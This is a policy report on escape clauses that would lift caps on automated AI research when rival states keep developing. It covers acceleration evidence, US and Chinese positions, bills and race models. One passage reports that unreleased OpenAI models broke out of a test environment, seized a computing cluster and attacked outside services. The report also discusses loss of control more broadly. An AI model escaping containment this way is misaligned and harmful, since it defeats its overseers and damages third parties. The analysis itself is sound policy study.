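# Escape clauses that lift domestic AI research restrictions when rival states continue

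## What is an escape clause for AI research restrictions?

An escape clause is a provision in a law or treaty that ends or loosens a restriction when a stated event occurs. Trade agreements and arms treaties have contained such provisions for decades. In AI policy, the clause applies to legal limits on automated AI research, meaning AI research and development carried out largely by AI systems. It would end those limits if a rival state continued development.

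For example, Country A might pass a law that forbids its AI companies to use more than a tenth of their research computing for experiments that AI systems design and run without human review. An escape clause in the law cancels this cap if the best model from Country B, a named rival, matches the score that Country A's best model had on a stated set of tests when the law took effect. The law governs companies in Country A, but the clause makes the cap depend on people abroad, whom Country A's courts and inspectors cannot reach.

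### Automated AI research and the reasons to limit it

Building a leading AI model takes engineering and research. Engineers write code, launch training runs and fix what breaks. Researchers decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill that people in the field call research taste. Automation has advanced far in engineering but less far in research taste.

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic released in June 2026, gives the fullest public figures on AI's contribution to AI development. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain because it counts lines and ignores their quality. The company also asks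 every new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without breaking the program. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

To test research taste, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the April 2026 model's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions came out ahead only about 20% of the time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a stricter test, which asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as a human one they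 had never seen. Given thousands of dollars of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

The think tank IFP gives two reasons for governments to consider limiting automated AI research. Automated research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare defences. Claude Mythos was a sharp jump in AI's cybersecurity abilities, and in IFP's most worrying scenario, jumps of that size come every week or every day. Automation could also reduce human oversight. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. People already struggle to control today's models, and would find it harder to control models that other models had designed quickly.

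That same month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. Pacing has since become the common word for deliberately limiting the speed of this research, usually through coordination among states. IFP finds the term vague and proposes a conditional version, in which officials define which research activities pose severe risks and only companies that cross such a threshold face incentives to shift computing power and staff to safety work or to spreading existing AI. IFP also warns that a slowdown has drawbacks, including delayed cures for diseases.

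How much automation has already sped up AI progress is disputed, and the answer affects how quickly a rival could catch up with a country that caps its research. Suppose a rival is twelve months behind at the ordinary pace. It would reach the capped country's present level in six months if automation doubled its pace, but in ten if automation increased its pace by only a fifth.

The main evidence for a large effect comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI assistance responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) lists three weaknesses: the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, it falls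 to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Earlier work suggested a small effect. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, put the overall speed-up in AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times, on the grounds that engineering is one part of research labour, research also needs computing for experiments, and better algorithms account for only part of AI progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, as one would expect if progress had not accelerated.

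Newer results, however, suggest an acceleration. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on that index, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as higher than the earlier trend predicted. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts that during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human ones. That revision relies on METR's estimate, so it adds little independent support. The balance of evidence favours a real acceleration at Anthropic, but nobody outside the company can determine its size.

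### The five parts of a clause

The sentence in Country A's law specifies only the trigger and its consequence. A clause that officials could apply has five parts, and the right-hand column below fills in the missing ones.

| Part | Meaning | A fuller version of Country A's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that brings the clause into effect | Country B's best model matches Country A's earlier score |
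| Evidence | The information that may count as proof of the event | Tests that Country A's agency runs on models it can obtain, plus intelligence reports |
| Determination | The official finding, by a named person or body, that the trigger has occurred | A written finding by the head of that agency |
| Release | The loosening that follows, full or partial | The cap ends altogether |
| Return to restriction | The conditions that bring the limit back | Country B accepts an equal cap |

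Evidence can be inconclusive even where access is good. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators read a private version of the company's risk report and other confidential data. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If cooperating experts can leave that question open, a government watching a foreign laboratory from outside will often have to do the same. Tests help only partly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the skills AI needs for research are becoming harder to measure even in public models. Measuring those skills in a rival's unreleased models, which outsiders cannot freely test, is harder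 still.

Whoever makes the determination also chooses how much doubt to tolerate about whether a rival is continuing its research. A clause that requires positive proof keeps the cap in place through long periods of uncertainty, while one that lets an official act on reasonable suspicion may end the cap early. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. In this report, what lifts the pause is the escape clause's trigger, and who adjudicates is part of the determination.

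An escape clause can lift only part of a restriction. Country A could raise its cap from a tenth of research computing to a third, or lift the cap only for companies that accept government inspectors. A partial release gives up less safety each time the rival takes a step, but it also recovers less of Country A's lead, which is the time the rival would need to reach Country A's present capability.

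Drafters can easily forget to provide for restoring the restrictions, and the choice of trigger may make that impossible. A trigger based only on Country B's test scores has no natural way to reverse, because Country B will never lose a capability it has gained. A trigger based on conduct, such as running automated research above a stated scale, can reverse when the conduct stops. Even then, a reinstated cap only slows further work, and Country A's companies keep the models and methods they developed while the cap was lifted.

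### Entry conditions and release conditions

An escape clause is a release condition, meaning that the restriction begins now and ends if rival states do not hold back. People often confuse this with an entry condition, under which no restriction begins until rivals accept one too.

Anthropic's position in June 2026 was an entry condition. The company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that outsiders could verify. Until they do, Anthropic has no obligation to slow down or pause, and its research continues. The best-known American example of a release condition is a 1992 law on nuclear testing, which set a date for the country's tests to end but let the ban lapse if another state tested after that date.

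The difference is clearest when the rival does nothing. Suppose Country A passes a cap in January, when it has a twelve-month lead, and Country B ignores every invitation to join. Under an entry condition, the cap never takes effect, and Country A's companies carry on as before. Under a release condition, the cap binds from January until Country B catches up, which takes six to ten months at the speeds worked out above. Country A gains that much time for safety work but loses its lead.

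Poor information also has opposite effects under the two rules. If Country A cannot tell whether Country B has stopped, an entry condition keeps Country A's restriction from starting, so research continues. If Country A cannot tell whether Country B has caught up, a release condition keeps the restriction in force, at least where the law demands proof.

The rival's incentives also differ. Under an entry condition, Country A restrains its research only once there is an agreement, so Country B gets nothing until it signs. Under a release condition, Country B benefits from Country A's restraint from the first day and risks only losing it. A cautious government in Country B might value that restraint enough to match it, while an ambitious one could use the months to catch up and then let the clause lift Country A's restrictions.

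### Restrictions in force in late 2026

Existing American rules mostly concern disclosure and the release of finished models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of frontier AI models from January 2028.

Federal controls are more forceful and much less open. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for frontier models, and the administration has kept its terms secret. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and reports that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6 model. The government was stricter with Anthropic. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the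 Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) recounts that in June the Commerce Department, citing undefined national security concerns, ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Export controls kept the company's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks.

These rules already restrict some developers more than others. The framework reportedly exempts Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, after American technology companies objected to action against them. An American developer may thus face a federal review before releasing a model at home, while a Chinese competitor's downloadable model faces none. This difference comes from an exemption in rules the public cannot read, not from an escape clause.

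Some bills in Congress address AI research more directly. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, described by the Office of Rep. George Whitesides in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, would direct a federal testing centre to track how well AI systems conduct AI research on their own. It would also let evaluators request companies' internal figures on work done without human review, but it would not limit automated AI research. A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closer to a restriction. As Roll Call reported in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department exists and has issued safety rules, so the end of the pause depends on a domestic event. The bill addresses foreign states by requiring efforts to seek international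 agreements, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

Companies have discussed limits of their own. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models, using measures such as pretraining loss, which records how well a model predicts text before later training. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The promise would end when the company reached that milestone, regardless of what rival states did.

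As of early December 2026, no country appears to have enacted a cap on automated AI research, with or without an escape clause. The clause remains a proposal, and most of the evidence about how it would work comes from other fields where one state's restraint depended on another's conduct.

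## Who wants AI restraint to depend on rivals?

In 2026, American arguments about slowing AI were largely about China. Most participants said what American companies should do while Chinese companies carry on, but fewer said what should happen if China also held back. Readers need both answers to tell the four possible positions apart.

| Position | If China continues | If China also holds back |
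|---|---|---|
| No restraint | American research continues | American research continues |
| Entry condition | American research continues | The American restriction begins |
| Release condition | The restriction begins, then ends when the trigger occurs | The restriction stays |
| Restraint regardless of rivals | The restriction stays | The restriction stays |

While China continues its research, people who oppose any restraint and people who support an entry condition, under which restraint begins only if China stops, both want no domestic restrictions. Only a Chinese offer to stop would show who holds which view. Similarly, people who support a release condition, under which restrictions lift after a set trigger, would agree with supporters of unconditional restraint until the trigger occurred.

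### The Trump administration

On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in AI talks with China, argued against a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress pointed out that his reason depends on what China does, so Chinese cooperation might or might not change his answer. Bessent could therefore be willing to begin restraint if China does too, or he could oppose it altogether.

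President Trump was less open to AI restraint. In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Within days Trump cast the push as a conspiracy that benefits China, as Hsiao reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026). Amodei's plan already included coordination with China, so Trump was not simply objecting to its absence. About a week after hosting President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

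The Trump administration prefers promises from companies. At the White House on September 29, the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). A voluntary accord needs no escape clause, because a company that fears a Chinese competitor can stop complying.

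### The pacing letter and the company heads

The employees who signed July's pacing letter warned that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control them, but they did not explain how pacing would work. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Its request for international work suggests joint action, but a supporter of an entry condition and someone who wants the United States to go first could both have signed it.

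Senator Bernie Sanders cited two company heads' conditions for restraint in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill he introduced to halt data-centre construction. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too. Amodei said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Both conditions are for starting restraint. Hassabis's is harder to meet because he wants to know that others have stopped, which takes verification.

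In his own essays, Amodei makes some kinds of restraint depend on rivals but not others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, whatever anyone else did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, and the only step that depends on China, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

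By November, Amodei was asking for a federal law, which he outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human direction. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities, as Faisal reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026). He answered the objection that China would not follow with an argument that does not require Chinese agreement. As Mowshowitz summarized it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

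In the November essay, Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. On December 7, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and that he warned against unilateral American delays. The two statements differ on whether a joint pause would be desirable, but under either, American development continues while China's does.

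The size of the American lead explains much of this. In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Two months later he said American models were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, in a passage that StanislavKrym quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If American companies took an extra year or two to reach the critical level while Chinese companies kept their ordinary pace, the Americans would get there second, or at best at the same time. This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Washington accuses Chinese laboratories of copying American models, and if that copying matters much, an American slowdown would slow them too.

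Short delays use up far less of a lead. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. That delay used up between about a tenth and a quarter of a lead of that size. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company had also slowed internal work, "at a real competitive cost". Neither company waited for China to do the same.

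By the evening of the day the September essay appeared, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had backed it, as Parekh recounted in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and observed that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A common limit on the pace of development would tend to preserve the companies' current order. Bauschard (2026), who criticized Amodei's views on China in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it.

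### Restraint first

Several members of Congress want American restrictions to begin regardless of what China does. According to a summary published by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence outright, defining it as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had its rules in place. Individuals who broke the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The summary includes no escape clause that applies if a rival continues. The sponsors would use export controls and international agreements to restrain foreign developers.

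In a December 6 interview, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced AI models, building data centres and selling powerful chips to China, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). She also proposed a bipartisan committee of both houses on AI safety, modelled on the one Congress set up in 1946 to oversee atomic energy. Her pause would not depend on China accepting one, but halting chip sales would slow Chinese companies at the same time. She presents the whole package as a matter of national security, which is also the argument opponents of a pause make.

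Sanders's data-centre bill sets out the most exact terms for ending such a restriction. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, including any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has very dense server racks or liquid cooling. It would not cap automated AI research, and existing data centres could keep running, so companies could go on automating their research with the computing power they already had.

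The construction moratorium would last until Congress enacted laws under which the federal government approves AI products before release, workers share the economic gains, and new data centres meet conditions on electricity bills, the environment, local consent and union jobs. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Nothing in the bill makes the moratorium depend on a foreign state, so it would continue even if a Chinese model overtook every American one. Congress could repeal it at any time by passing another law.

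A separate section of the bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit sales of computing hardware, for use in AI data centres or in training and running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to the ones that would end the moratorium. China could therefore keep building data centres and still buy American chips if it adopted similar rules on product approval, jobs and siting, while a country that had halted all construction but lacked those rules could not buy them. The bill makes no exception for allies, and the export ban would take effect before the United States had passed such laws itself.

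Escape clauses and export controls both address the worry that a rival will overtake a country that restricts its own AI research. An escape clause lifts the restriction so that domestic companies can speed up again. Export controls leave the restriction in place and try to slow the rival, but they work only on hardware that the rival cannot make itself or buy elsewhere.

Older appeals, which Sanders also included in the bill's findings, are harder to classify. The 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Its signers wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include all key actors, which resembles an entry condition, but they also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, have since backed a ban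 on superintelligence that would be lifted only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the technology is safe, not because a rival had made progress.

### The Chinese side

China's government and its senior advisers reject a general slowdown. The Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposals as fearmongering meant to preserve American technological supremacy. At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, argued that evidence and market forces should set the speed of development, and that AI should be treated like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and room for innovation. Faisal's account of the forum draws on South China Morning Post reporting. Hsiao notes that European governments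 also ruled out halting AI, so few governments supported the coordinated slowdown that company heads wanted.

Gao would, however, restrict systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. Some automated AI research might qualify, since an AI system that designs its successor could change the successor's objectives. Xue Lan, who leads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance and moderated the panel, was more cautious than the other two. He warned that the companies behind the leading models might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. These are advisers' views and do not commit Beijing to anything.

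When China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi called in general terms for AI to stay "always under human control" and expressed some openness to international cooperation. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party has a selfish reason to mean it, because an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the party's rule, and Beijing probably expects such a system to come from an American laboratory under pressure from investors.

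Shortly before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published two principles for discussing AI with the United States. One was to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the other was that Washington must first prove that any rules bind its own companies. The broadcaster singled out Anthropic and suggested that the United States investigate its own firms, publish their rules and submit them to outside audits before asking anything of China. The Center for American Progress considers much of this already under way, citing investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and the Illinois audit law.

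The demand that Washington go first is also an entry condition, from the Chinese side. Bessent refuses to pause because China won't, and the Chinese broadcaster wants proof that American companies are bound before China discusses rules for Chinese companies. If both governments keep those positions, neither will restrict anything.

### The September and November talks

The September talks were briefly in doubt because one report beforehand denied that AI would come up. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng to discuss trade and AI just before Xi's visit and called the talks very successful, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described this as the two countries' first AI dialogue, held while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

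The three-day summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled another AI dialogue for November. Mills reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) that Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments", and that Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI unchanged.

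The Center for American Progress had hoped for five things from the September summit. The incident channel matches its proposed "AI red phone", and the November date matches its request for a further meeting. It had also asked the two governments to define a genuine security threat, publish their research on controlling AI, and issue a joint presidential statement on pacing. The announcements after the summit contained no agreement to slow research.

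In November, Bessent announced that the new dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement does not limit how fast either country can automate AI research. Through the incident channel, each government could learn of some of the other's accidents, but accident reports are weak evidence of how much automated research a country is doing.

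### Room for a release condition

None of these positions includes a release condition, although Amodei's case for domestic speed limits comes close. He argues that the United States can take precautions because it is ahead. That reason would disappear if the lead did, so a law built on his argument would need some provision in case a Chinese company caught up. The parts of his proposal described here don't include one.

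Neither side of the American debate has taken up the idea. People who want restraint regardless of rivals think uncontrolled AI is dangerous whoever builds it, and an escape clause would remove American safeguards just as a second country reached the dangerous level. People who refuse to slow down while China continues would object that the clause acts too late, after the United States has lost its lead. The clause might still win votes from legislators who want a pause but fear being blamed for handing China the lead. It would also partly meet the Chinese demand that American companies be bound first.

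Congress could add an escape clause to Sanders's data-centre bill, so that the moratorium could end either through legislation, as the bill already provides, or when, for example, China's AI computing capacity passed a stated size. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy use subpoenas and inspections to check that American companies are obeying the moratorium, but American subpoenas have no force in Chinese data centres. To measure China's capacity, the Secretary would have to rely on intelligence agencies and whatever the Chinese government chose to disclose.

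## Is a country safer if it matches a rival that continues?

The case for an escape clause assumes that a country becomes safer by resuming its own automated AI research once a rival refuses to stop. Resuming affects two dangers. One is rival dominance, in which the rival's AI becomes so much better than everyone else's that the rival's government can impose its will on other countries. The other is loss of control, in which somebody's AI escapes human control and does harm across borders. Resuming makes rival dominance less likely because the country's own companies can keep up, but it makes loss of control more likely because more laboratories are doing dangerous research in a hurry.

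Advocates of racing stress dominance, drawing on A.F.K. Organski's idea that a clear preponderance of power prevents war because the weaker side would be foolish to fight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes their conclusion. Critics of racing worry more about losing control of AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would leave less time and money for research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, and would encourage secrecy that makes public debate harder.

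### An example with invented numbers

Suppose Country A has capped its automated research and Country B, its rival, continues. The numbers here are invented. A loss-of-control disaster causes 100 units of harm, whichever country is responsible, and rival dominance causes Country A D units of harm. If Country A keeps its cap, Country B's work carries a 10% chance of disaster, and if no disaster occurs, Country B gains dominance half the time. If Country A releases its cap, the two countries race and take less care, so each side's work carries a 15% chance of disaster. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 1 − (0.85 × 0.85), or 27.75%, but Country B's chance of dominance falls to 10%.

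| | Country A keeps its cap | Country A releases its cap |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 10% | 27.75% |
| Chance of rival dominance if no disaster occurs | 50% | 10% |
| Overall chance of rival dominance | 45% | 7.2% |
| Expected loss | 10 + 0.45 × D | 27.75 + 0.072 × D |

Release raises the expected loss from disaster by 17.75 and lowers the expected loss from rival dominance by about 0.378 × D, where D is the loss if the rival becomes dominant, on a scale where a disaster is 100. These amounts are equal when D is about 47, so release reduces the total expected loss only if rival dominance would be more than about 47% as bad as a disaster.

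Now suppose that Country A starts with a long lead, so that Country B would gain dominance only 15% of the time with the cap in place. Country B does the same research as before, with the same 10% risk of disaster. The expected loss from keeping the cap is now 10 + 0.135 × D, and the break-even value of D rises to about 283, nearly three times the loss from the disaster. Even if release removed every chance of rival dominance, the break-even value would be about 131. A government that regards disaster as the worst outcome should therefore keep its cap under these conditions.

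Country B continued its research in both versions, and only Country A's lead changed. An official who rates the harm of rival dominance at 75 should release the cap when the lead is short and keep it when the lead is long. A clause triggered by Country B's continued research would end the cap in both cases, so the length of the lead is a better guide than whether a rival continues.

A lead also shrinks while the cap is in force, which is the best argument for a release condition. The official in the example would keep the cap until Country B's chance of dominance under restraint reached about 34%, then release it. But the clause can take effect too late to help. If Country A fell so far behind that release could cut Country B's chance only from 50% to 30%, the break-even value would be about 76, and the same official would no longer think release worthwhile.

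The example leaves out whatever Country A's researchers learn about safety during the cap, which favours keeping the cap, and the benefits of AI that Country A gives up, which favour lifting it.

Estimates suggest that the American lead is short. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Amodei more recently put the lead at six to twelve months.

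However, a country could catch up in AI without becoming dominant. Anthropic has claimed that a state could deploy a new military AI capability within weeks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His research found that electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also notes that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, despite China's strong cloud companies. If he is right, Country B's chance of dominance could be low even when its models are as good as Country A's. Ding concedes that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies if it begins to improve itself, and automated research is the most likely way it would do so.

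### The marginal-risk argument

Developers often defend their own AI work with the marginal-risk argument, that one's own restraint matters little once others already impose the danger. Scher and colleagues recount that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race towards superintelligence because he believed it would happen without him. In the example, this argument implies that Country A's release would leave the chance of disaster at 10%. Release would then be the better choice if rival dominance did any harm at all.

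The argument is sound for a fixed danger that everyone shares. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such a danger with two competing firms. Disaster occurs when AI technology crosses an unknown threshold, so only the level of the more advanced firm matters. A firm that follows a step behind adds no risk, because the leader has already passed that level without a disaster.

Even there, the argument justifies research only by the trailing firm. Once that firm overtakes the leader, it is the one moving towards the threshold, and all the further risk comes from its own work. American companies are ahead, so the argument cannot justify their most advanced research. If a Chinese company overtook them, the argument would justify American research only up to the Chinese level. The clause described for Country A ends the cap altogether, which would let its companies go past Country B's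 level.

The danger of losing control also partly adds up across laboratories, because each trains its own models, has its own security and can make its own mistakes. OpenAI's July breakout depended on how that company had contained its models, and a second laboratory doing similar work adds another chance for containment to fail. In the example, 12.75 of the 17.75 percentage points that release adds to the chance of disaster come from Country A's own research, and the other five come from Country B taking less care once it has a competitor.

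The result therefore depends on how much risk Country A adds. Suppose its companies are unusually careful, so their work carries a 5% risk, and Country B's risk stays at 10% because it does not speed up in response. The combined chance of disaster is then 14.5%, and with a short lead the break-even value of D falls from 47 to about 12. Someone who trusts American laboratories to be that careful, and expects China to go at the same speed regardless, has a reasonable case for release.

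Competition tends to undermine such care. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that each choose how much safety to trade for speed. In the basic version, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. Letting the loser's work contribute as well adds a second source of risk and makes both states less careful. Safety becomes a public good, since each state bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. If the states do not know their own or each other's capabilities, are highly hostile to each other (0.9 on a scale with a maximum of 1) and contribute equally to the risk, each invests only 55% as much in safety as when only the winner's work counts.

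### What race models imply about a shrinking lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each team has a fixed skill level and chooses a precaution level from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's precaution level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

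Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and takes precautions s. The second team could draw level by cutting its own precautions to s − Δ, which would give it a project worth s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can take precautions up to that level without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. With enmity of 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 can be completely safe. If its lead is 0.45, it takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%, and if it has no lead, it takes no precautions.

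That result is a problem for an escape clause that ends a cap when the rival catches up, because the race would then start when both sides have the most reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues did not model caps, and their teams compete once for a single prize, so the result indicates only the direction of the effect, not its size. It still suggests that a country that expects to lift its cap eventually should do so while it has some lead left.

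Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reached a different result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states learn over time and can wait, use a weaker version of the technology that they understand well, or use the most powerful version they have. Either state's attempt can cause a shared disaster. A laggard that is far behind usually holds back because it has little chance of winning. A capable but frustrated laggard that dreads losing is more dangerous, because its only chance of winning is to cut corners. If it catches up, it may become more careful, because it can then compete without cutting corners. A gap is riskier than a tie when enmity between the states is high and there is also a high chance that the laggard's inferior version would work well enough to end the race.

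A country with a cap might therefore sometimes lower the risk by letting a bitter and capable rival catch up. Lifting the cap to regain the lead could leave that rival behind and frustrated again. The two papers reach different conclusions because Armstrong and colleagues count only the danger from the winner's project, whereas Stafford and colleagues let the losing side cause the disaster before anyone has won. Automated AI research looks more like the second case, since a trailing laboratory can also lose control of its models. Both papers find that less enmity never makes the race more dangerous.

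*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the worry about laggards. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk to the participant that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind led to unsafe choices, which attitudes to risk alone could not explain. Because each participant's risk affected only themselves, the experiment did not test how people treat a disaster that would also hit their opponent.

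None of these results means that a leader must start racing when its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes the level that safety research can handle. In their pacing strategy, the follower always races. The leader goes a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. So far this resembles an escape clause, but once the firms are tied, both pause unless they are already too far beyond the safe level, in which case they race.

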